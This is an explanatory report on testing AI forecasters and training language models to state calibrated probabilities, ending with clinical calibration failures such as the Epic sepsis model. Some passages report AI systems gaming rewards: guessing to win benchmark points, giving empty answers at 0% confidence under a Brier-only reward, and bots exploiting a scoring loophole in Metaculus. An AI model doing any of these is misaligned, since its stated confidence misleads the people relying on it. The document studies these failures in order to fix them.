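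Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. One surprise at 5% is weak evidence of poor calibration. A long run of underestimates is stronger evidence, though they may all come from one mistaken view of how fast AI improves.

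### Answers that leak into backtests

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often use a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a backtest can reveal the outcome to the model.

The first is logical. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a test in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already "no". A model that knew the date of the test could infer the answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found such giveaways in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another. Test designers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the date of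 the test.

Questions written from news reports after the event have a related flaw, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of that dataset's questions were too specific in this way, and even simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

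Search engines can also leak information about later events. Websites update old pages without changing the date, so a search limited to the past can return later news. More subtly, later events can affect how results are ranked. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19. FutureSearch's archive for the 1,417-question test sends each query to a live search engine and then keeps only the pages for which it has an archived copy, so later events can still affect which pages come up.

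Finally, the answer may be in the model's training data. Stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a November meeting between the US and Chinese presidents. They couldn't rule out a lucky guess, since in October newspapers had discussed a possible meeting.

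FutureSearch checked whether Claude Opus 5 already knew the outcomes in the later test, whose questions began around the model's stated training cutoff of May 2026. The model correctly answered none of five questions about hard-to-guess events in May. Its lead over other models was no larger on the questions closest to its training period, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of them. FutureSearch found no sign that the model knew the outcomes, but acknowledged that more recent knowledge of the news may have helped it search.

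Small leaks can change a ranking. If a system with a Brier score of 0.130 got perfect scores on 10% of the questions because those questions revealed the answer, its average would fall to 0.117. That drop of 0.013 is about the size of the gap between first and second place in the table above. Leaks also complicate training a model on past outcomes.

### Copying the market

A forecaster can do well on a market question by repeating the market's price. ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A skilled independent forecaster would also tend to agree with the market, but probably not that closely.

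Dominus calculated that an entrant who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have had an index of about 70.9 on market questions on 11 August 2026. Superforecasters, who had also seen the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's best entry scored 76.6, but three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries did no better than copying the price would have.

Dominus also tested 527 entries separately. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The test uses the market price on the due date, ten days later than the price the entries were shown, so Dominus isn't quite right to say they lost to the price they were shown. The later price had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the displayed price, so an entry that copied the displayed price would also have lost. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each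 beat even the later price when Dominus tested them alone. Testing them alone is reasonable because others had singled them out beforehand.

Access to the market price greatly improved the forecasts of the institute's own baseline models, which have no search tools. Across 30 runs on identical questions, their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Systems that do their own research would surely lose less without the price, but nobody has published a test of the best ones without access to market prices. This matters because the questions on which users most need an AI forecast often have no market.

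Paleka and colleagues suggest showing every system the market price and scoring only its improvement on that price. ForecastBench's adjusted score already measures that improvement, with zero meaning no better than the market. The published index doesn't show this comparison, and it also drifts over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their adjusted score of −0.0173 hadn't changed. It fell because the average difficulty of the question pool had risen, which lowers everyone's index.

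### Which questions, and who settles them

Prediction market users ask about what interests them. According to Paleka and colleagues, Polymarket has a disproportionate number of questions about sports and cryptocurrency prices, and Manifold has many personal ones, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym. Questions generated from datasets are also skewed. In the version of ForecastBench they examined, half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. A model that is good at predicting whether the number of clashes will rise next month may not be good at predicting whether a ceasefire will hold.

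The mix of questions also determines which forecasting skill improves the average score most. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly and says 50% for the rest, for an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another always says 5% for the rare events but predicts the coin tosses better than chance, scoring 0.15 on them. The second forecaster wins with a lower average of about 0.10, even though the first would be much more useful to an emergency planner.

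Then someone has to decide what happened. Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and in earlier work Paleka and colleagues found error rates of 1–5% when they used an AI search tool to settle questions. Metaculus cancelled 30 of its 327 bot questions in spring 2026. Even a few wrong answers distort the scores for small probabilities. If an event has a true chance p and a share e of answers is recorded the wrong way round, the chance of a recorded "yes" is

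p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If an event has a 1% chance of happening and 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, it will be recorded as having happened about 3.9% of the time. A forecaster who correctly says 1% will then look overconfident, and one who never goes below 4% will get a better average score. This is one reason for a contest bot to avoid very low probabilities, but a dam operator who relies on the same bot would see a risk about four times the true one.

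### Outcomes that move together

Significance tests usually assume that questions are independent. World events often aren't, because one election or pandemic can decide dozens of questions. If the score differences on n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, the variance of their mean is larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)r.

If the scores on the 99 questions had a correlation of only 0.02 with one another, the variance of their average would be 2.96 times as large as for independent questions. The 99 questions would then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval for spring 2026 would widen from −1.25 ± 3.6 to −1.25 ± 6.2. Metaculus gives less weight to related questions in its bot contest, but it weights all questions equally in the comparison with the Pros.

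Linked outcomes can also make a calibration test misleading. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, so the questions about each cardinal's chances all depend on a single event. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Events given 10% then happen 20% of the time, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated despite being more informative. The second forecaster still has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

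### Why contests reward exaggeration

Shared causes are most damaging when only the top place counts. Suppose 21 bots answer hundreds of questions that all depend on an election, which either of two parties is equally likely to win. Each event has an 80% chance if the first party wins and a 20% chance if the second does, so an honest bot says 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. Ten bots assume the first party will win and say 80%, and the other ten assume the second will win and say 20%. Whoever wins, ten bots will score about 0.16 and ten about 0.52. The honest bot therefore always comes eleventh, although the other bots' expected score of 0.34 is much worse than its own.

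The Brier score is still proper here, but as in the one-day rain contest, a prize for first place gives forecasters a reason to maximise their chance of winning rather than minimise their expected loss. A forecaster who is unlikely to win honestly can improve the odds by taking risks. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), by Witkowski and colleagues, describes a model in which each forecaster cares about both a proper score and a bonus for being the best. The bonus can make misreporting worthwhile, and forecasters in real competitions do misreport. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said they chose answers to maximise their chance of winning.

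Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Metaculus tournaments that paid only the top few places created the same incentive and also gave entrants a reason not to share information. The 2026 Cup divided its $5,000 among the human entrants in proportion to their points, which weakens the incentive. A lottery could remove it if each entrant's chance of winning rose linearly with a proper score, because the forecast with the best expected score would then also give the best chance of winning.

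It isn't clear that language models gamble in this way, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that current ones are consistent enough to do so. But the top score can overstate a system's skill even if no system is gambling. If developers test hundreds of systems that lean in different directions, the winner will probably be one whose leaning happened to suit that period. Testing the winner again on a different period helps. Metaculus partly guards against this problem by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and comparing it with the Pros on another. Both sets come from the same season, though, so a lucky assumption about that season's main event could help a bot on both.

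### What live tests fix

A live test asks about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak, whatever the model's training cutoff and even if the search engine handles dates badly. Hiding the Pros' forecasts stops bots from copying them, although a bot can still look up a prediction market on the same event.

Live questions can still be unrepresentative, badly worded or linked to one another, and a contest prize distorts forecasts just as much when the events have not yet happened. Some flaws come from the format. On questions with whole-number answers, some bots put spikes of probability density on the whole numbers, exploiting the loophole known from the Southampton challenge. Human entrants cannot easily do this on a screen, so Metaculus now converts such questions to close the loophole. Its software also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within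 the allowed range, so bots escape the penalty for their worst answers.

Live results also arrive late. ForecastBench waits 50 days before placing a system on its main leaderboard. Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, which Metaculus published in September, covers questions that had closed by mid-April. Developers may change their bots during a season, so the version a customer buys may not be the one that produced the score.

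Paleka and colleagues recommend trading on prediction markets as a final test, since a forecaster profits only by knowing something that the price doesn't reflect. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September 2026, and that a developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a few of the many people who make risky bets will always do extremely well by luck. Profits, like scores, should be reported for several separate periods, along with the risks taken.

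None of these tests uses the questions that a particular ministry, hospital or aid agency would ask, and systems may perform differently on those. Good Judgment proposes a contest with questions from public and private decision-makers, over various periods and with updates along the way. An organisation could do this on a small scale by writing its own questions before it buys a system, including some with no market forecast to copy, and recording each forecast with its date.

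## Can a language model be trained to state honest probabilities?

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It can also write a probability as part of its answer, such as "80%". Forecasting contests score the written probability, which can differ from the computed ones.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

A model asked for the capital of Australia might give a 60% probability to starting its answer with "Canberra" and 35% to starting with "The", which reflects uncertainty about wording rather than geography. Word probabilities are easier to interpret on a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is one letter. If a model gives B a probability of 70%, we can check how often its 70% answers are right. A model can also state its confidence, which works for any kind of answer, but that statement is just more generated text,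 and next-word training does not tie it to how often the model is right.

Word probabilities are also misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning usually leads to one answer, so the model gives that answer's words a probability close to 100% even if the reasoning is wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities as a measure of confidence and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36, an average gap of 36 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

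Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to produce calibrated word probabilities because it minimises the logarithmic score of the next word over a huge body of text. If the model's high probabilities were systematically too high, lowering them would improve the score, so training tends to remove the error. Post-training, the second stage, instead rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

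*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers to which GPT-3.5 assigned a similar probability.

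The evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), training two open models on people's preferences gave the worst calibration of the methods compared, and further training aimed at calibration improved it. Damani and colleagues measured stated confidence in three small open models before and after training that rewarded only right answers. On subjects outside that training, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 for Qwen2.5, but barely changed for OLMo-2 (0.48 both times) and Qwen3 (0.28 to 0.29). The main problem may therefore be that such training doesn't correct overconfidence. Larger 2026 models do much better on forecasting questions, where FutureSearch's results imply typical calibration gaps of about 5 to 11 percentage points.

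### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading language models encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with a chance p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

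Guessing is one cause of a model's false answers. Another is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but it would then score lower on most benchmarks.

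Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from answering at the 75% threshold and −1 point at the 90% threshold, so it should answer the first time and abstain the second. Evaluators can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's error rate falls as it should.

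The argument proves that guessing raises scores on these benchmarks, but it doesn't establish how many of a model's false statements result from guessing, because developers can train on rewards that differ from the benchmarks' grading. The choice of threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake would do, which varies by use. Their three grades don't distinguish a small error from a large one, and they fit a single fact better than a biography with fifty claims. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises its score when the search finds nothing.

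The proposal seems right for tests of short factual answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) later repeated the complaint about benchmarks and extended it to the reward models used in training, some of which give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct.

However, training a model with a single confidence threshold teaches it little about probabilities. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This creates the same incentive as a 50% threshold, so the model learned at most whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. When they then told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error was 0.31.

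### Adding a Brier penalty

Averaging over every threshold solves this problem, much as the Brier score averages evenly over users' cost-loss ratios. If the threshold score is multiplied by 2(1 − t) and a model answers whenever t is below its stated confidence q, its average score is one point for being right, minus the Brier score of q.

Damani and colleagues arrived at the same formula by a different route and used it as a reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each a reward, and the training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Higher rewards are better, so the Brier score is subtracted. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

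p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

An honest model, whose stated confidence q equals its probability p of being right, has an expected reward of p². A model can therefore raise its expected reward by finding a better answer or by stating its confidence more accurately, and it never has to trade one for the other. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% and 0.27 when it states 90%. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance lowers the expected reward to 0.09, even if the model states 30%.

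The reward needs both parts. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this penalty, it began to produce empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it doesn't work as a replacement for the Brier penalty. If the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

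| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier penalty | Expected reward, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

When the chance of success, p, is 10%, a sincere attempt scores worse than a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence. The attempt scores better only if p is above about 65%. Raising the reward for correctness shrinks the problem but can't remove it, because the difference between the logarithmic penalties for right and wrong answers grows without limit as p approaches zero.

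Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic penalty, it almost always gave the invalid answer, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34% and its ECE was 0.02. But on real questions, the logarithmic version was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%) and slightly less well calibrated.

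### What the Brier penalty achieved

In the main experiment, researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

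One baseline was the same model trained only to answer correctly. Two others paired that model with a separate confidence estimator. In one, the estimator was a second language model trained to predict whether an answer was correct. In the other, it was a probe, a simple formula fitted to the answering model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
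|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| The same, with a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. The second model did nearly as well but required running two large models. In a similar experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems, the penalty cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and the second model also reached 0.10. Training with the penalty is therefore convenient, but on familiar questions it is only modestly better than using a separate judge.

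The reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. On HotpotQA, the model rewarded only for right answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped that analysis.

Other researchers have since modified the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same combination of correctness and Brier score, and aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes another method, DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because the two goals can require conflicting changes to the model's weights.

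### Learning from real events

Training a model to forecast a real yes-or-no event doesn't require a separate reward for correctness. The model can't swap the event for one that is certain not to happen, so any strictly proper score, including the logarithmic score, gives it a reason to state an honest probability.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. For each question, the model received news headlines published before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score. They trained on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught the model the outcomes.

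GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, can undermine a proper score because of how it scales rewards. It compares several responses to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 10% and 0%. If the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast scores 0.01 higher. If it does, the 10% forecast scores 0.19 higher. The honest forecast is better on average, since 10% of 0.19 is more than 90% of 0.01. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal, so training favors the 0% forecast, which scores higher nine times out of ten. In an experiment by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained this way were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish, and the researchers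 had to add penalties for that.

The best version used another 100,000 computer-generated questions for training and combined seven forecasts for each test question. The table shows its results on 1,265 questions from after the training period.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
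| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, but the market was much better than either.

Several successors appeared in 2026. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes one in which the forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised that model's score by 7 points when it was given research on each question and by only 3 when it wasn't.

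Afifi and colleagues therefore included the research in the training, so that the model also learned what to search for. The model's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128. They report that it beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256, but both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The market scored 0.189. Calibration improved by a similar proportion in a version with no search, which suggests that much of the gain came from stating less extreme probabilities, not from finding better evidence.

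Training a model on outcomes seems to matter more than which proper score is used. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of gpt-oss-120b on five different scores and tested them on 965 questions. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186 and an ECE of 0.110. The copies trained on the Brier score and the logarithmic score both had Brier scores of 0.165, with ECEs of 0.057 and 0.043 respectively. The worst copy was trained on a score that puts most of its weight on probabilities near 50%. Its ECE was 0.095, perhaps because that score hardly penalises errors among the low probabilities that were appropriate for most of the questions. Most of the comparisons rest on a single training run, so the small differences could be due to chance.

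All but one of these projects train on past events, which risks leaking the answers to the model. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by generating about 2,000 questions a day about events that haven't happened yet. It stores the model's forecasts and updates the model once the outcomes are known.

### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

Improvements in a model's probabilities from training carry over well to new questions of a similar kind. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 computer-generated questions based on news stories, then tested it on 293 questions written by people on Metaculus. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.218 to 0.104 and its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Most of the test questions still concerned public events of the kind newspapers cover.

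Results on subjects further from the training data are encouraging but weaker. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training on forecasting questions also improved calibration on other tasks, and an earlier version of the paper reported fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the Brier penalty had an average ECE of 0.21 on the six other tests, but the ECE varied widely between them. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA, where the model got 61% of the answers right, and 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right. A user who had seen only the TriviaQA result would have trusted the model's answers on obscure facts far too much.

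Good calibration on a new subject can also be a coincidence. The model trained only on right answers looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it stated 85–100% confidence on everything and happened to get about 90% of those questions right. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that nobody had tested one such news-trained forecaster in expert tournaments or with real money.

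### Does a calibrated statement reveal what the model represents?

Good calibration doesn't show how the model produced its probabilities. Like a base-rate forecaster, a model that stated 62% for every HotpotQA answer would have been almost perfectly calibrated, because about 62% of the answers were correct. Damani and colleagues' model did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not very well, with an AUC of 0.69 where chance is 0.5.

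The model's stated confidences were also inconsistent with each other. Its confidences in incompatible answers to the same question should have added up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other subjects.

The model's written analysis of its uncertainty is not a reliable guide to its workings either. Damani and colleagues trained some classifiers to predict whether an answer was right from the solution and the analysis, and others from the solution alone. The analysis helped small classifiers, but a larger one did as well without it as with it, so the solution already contained the useful information.

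Several studies cited by Damani and colleagues found that a model's activations may hold information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tests whether this remains true even after training meant to calibrate the stated confidence. In Damani and colleagues' comparison, though, a probe of the activations had an AUC of only 0.55, worse than the stated confidence of the model trained with the penalty. The information may still have been present, because the probe was a very simple formula and was applied to a different model, the one trained only to be right.

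## Why does calibration fail when a model is put to use?

Calibration depends on the population as well as the model, so the claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete without the patients, places and dates used to check it.

### When the base rate changes

If an illness affects 10% of a hospital's patients, then 1,000 of every 10,000 patients are ill and 9,000 are not. A model gives a 30% probability of illness to 1,000 of these patients, of whom 300 are ill and 700 are healthy, so the 30% is correct.

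A second hospital buys the model. Only 2% of its patients have the illness, but its ill and healthy patients each resemble their counterparts in the first hospital. Of every 10,000 patients, 200 are ill, and the model gives a 30% forecast to 60 of them, the same share as in the first hospital. It also gives a 30% forecast to about 762 of the 9,800 healthy patients. Only 60 of these 822 patients are ill, so a patient who gets a 30% forecast has about a 7% chance of being ill.

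The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

new odds = old odds × (odds of illness in the new hospital ÷ odds of illness in the old one).

The old odds for this patient are 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. The odds of illness are 0.0204 in the new hospital and 0.111 in the old one. The new odds are therefore 0.429 × 0.0204/0.111, or 0.079, which is a probability of 7.3%.

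The model ranks patients equally well in both hospitals, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would find nothing wrong. But if its doctors order a risky procedure whenever the predicted chance of illness is above 20%, they will order it for all 822 patients.

The correction assumes that the illness looks the same in both places. Suppose instead that the second hospital has fewer cases because its patients are younger, and that the model already takes age into account correctly. The model's 30% forecasts could then be right in both hospitals, and there would just be fewer of them in the second. Applying the formula would make a correct probability wrong. The base rate alone doesn't show whether a model needs correcting, so someone has to check how many of the patients given each forecast had the illness.

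### Four other causes

The inputs can change while the right probability for each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a new scanner may produce blurrier images than the ones a model learned from. A model that gave the right probability for every possible image would stay calibrated, but real models are reliable mainly on the kinds of image they have seen often.

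The link between inputs and outcomes can also change. If a better treatment halves the death rate among patients with a given set of test results, a model trained on older records will predict twice their actual risk of death. Detecting this error requires data on new outcomes, because the test results look the same as before.

Calibration can fail when measurements change, even if the patients stay the same. A laboratory may switch to a more sensitive test, or doctors may adopt a new definition of a disease, so that the model predicts something slightly different from what the hospital now records.

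Finally, a model may have been wrong about some groups all along. Suppose it forecasts a 20% risk for every patient in two equally large groups, but the true risk is 10% in the younger group and 30% in the older one. The model is calibrated across the two groups combined. If a ward for older patients adopts it, the forecasts there will be ten percentage points too low, even though neither the model nor the risk in either group has changed.

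Several causes of miscalibration often act together. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a Dutch model designed for primary care, which researchers also tested on 440 patients at a teaching hospital. A simplified version had an AUC of 0.80 there and the full version 0.84, so both still ranked patients well. But 37% of the patients had sepsis, 1.4 to 1.5 times as many as the model predicted. The different kind of patient and an older definition of sepsis could both have contributed to this gap. At a second hospital the AUC was only 0.70, so ranking can also get worse in a new setting.

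### Image classifiers on damaged pictures

Covariate shift is the easiest of these causes to study, because researchers can create it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on clean pictures, then tested them on pictures damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also tested a model that predicts whether people will click on an online advertisement, creating the shift by replacing some of the information about each advertisement and user with random values.

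The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of an ordinary network with that of two remedies, temperature scaling fitted to undamaged data and a deep ensemble of ten networks. The "bad" columns give the 75th percentile of ECE across the altered datasets.

| Method | ImageNet, typical damage | ImageNet, bad damage | Advertisements, typical | Advertisements, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
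| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly damaged photographs, but its benefit shrank as the damage increased. On the advertisements, it made the network's calibration worse. The ensemble was by far the best calibrated on damaged photographs, and five networks were enough to keep most of that advantage. On the advertisements, the ensemble had a better Brier score than the ordinary network but no better ECE.

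The models also got worse at telling cases apart. The image classifiers made more mistakes as the damage increased, and the advertisement model's AUC fell. But when Ovadia and colleagues split the advertisement model's Brier score into its parts, they found that most of the deterioration came from miscalibration. A model can't avoid losing accuracy when a picture is too blurred to recognise, but it could in principle stay calibrated by lowering its confidence.

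Sometimes none of the answers a model can choose from is correct. In another of their experiments, networks were trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were correct.

The methods that were best calibrated on clean pictures were often not the best on damaged ones, so a test on clean pictures could not have predicted these results. A developer could easily have run the damage test beforehand, since it needs only the existing test pictures and software to alter them. But the test reveals weaknesses only to the kinds of damage someone thinks to include.

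### Do newer classifiers have the same problem?

These results no longer hold for all image classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) repeated the test on three older and three newer classifiers, using 19 kinds of image damage. The older ones became more overconfident as the damage increased, as in 2019. The newer ones were underconfident on clean pictures, and their calibration error fell as the damage increased.

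This improvement came partly because underconfidence on clean pictures offset the overconfidence that damage to pictures usually causes. Suppose a network has 80% confidence in its answers on clean pictures, and 90% of them are right. On blurred pictures, its confidence falls to 76% and its accuracy to 77%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one, although the network has become worse at recognising pictures.

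Recalibrating a network on clean pictures can make its calibration worse on damaged ones. For ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, temperature scaling cut the ECE on clean pictures from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another newer network, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of damage and by 0.034 at the highest. A developer who chose the recalibrated version of EVA for its results on clean pictures would have ended up with worse calibration on the most damaged ones.

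The newer networks' resilience also depended on the kind of image. Hekler and colleagues further trained two of them on about 10,000 images of skin lesions and then damaged the test images in 15 ways. Calibration error rose with the number of mistakes, as it had for older networks. They infer that the resilience came mainly from earlier training on huge numbers of similar pictures, which helps more with ordinary photographs than with medical images. A hospital therefore can't rely on calibration results from ordinary photographs.

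Other recent evidence is more favourable. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that classifiers adapted from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) had substantially better calibration under shift with every recalibration method it tested. It attributed the gain to the pretraining rather than the networks' size. Recalibration also worked better under shift when the recalibration data included images that belonged to none of the classes.

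*M-PFT* (2026) tested models that link pictures with text on four altered versions of ImageNet: sketches, artworks, newly collected photographs and photographs that are unusually hard to classify. On one set of classes, the average ECE was 3.9 percentage points with no further training and 2.0 with the paper's training method. On classes left out of that training, the method's ECE was also about 2.0 points. Calibration can therefore remain good under substantial changes, although an average over four datasets may hide a poor result on one.

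### The Epic sepsis model

The most closely studied clinical example is a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis. It comes from Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the original version, which used the electronic record to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the university's researchers found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

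Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients and hospitals.

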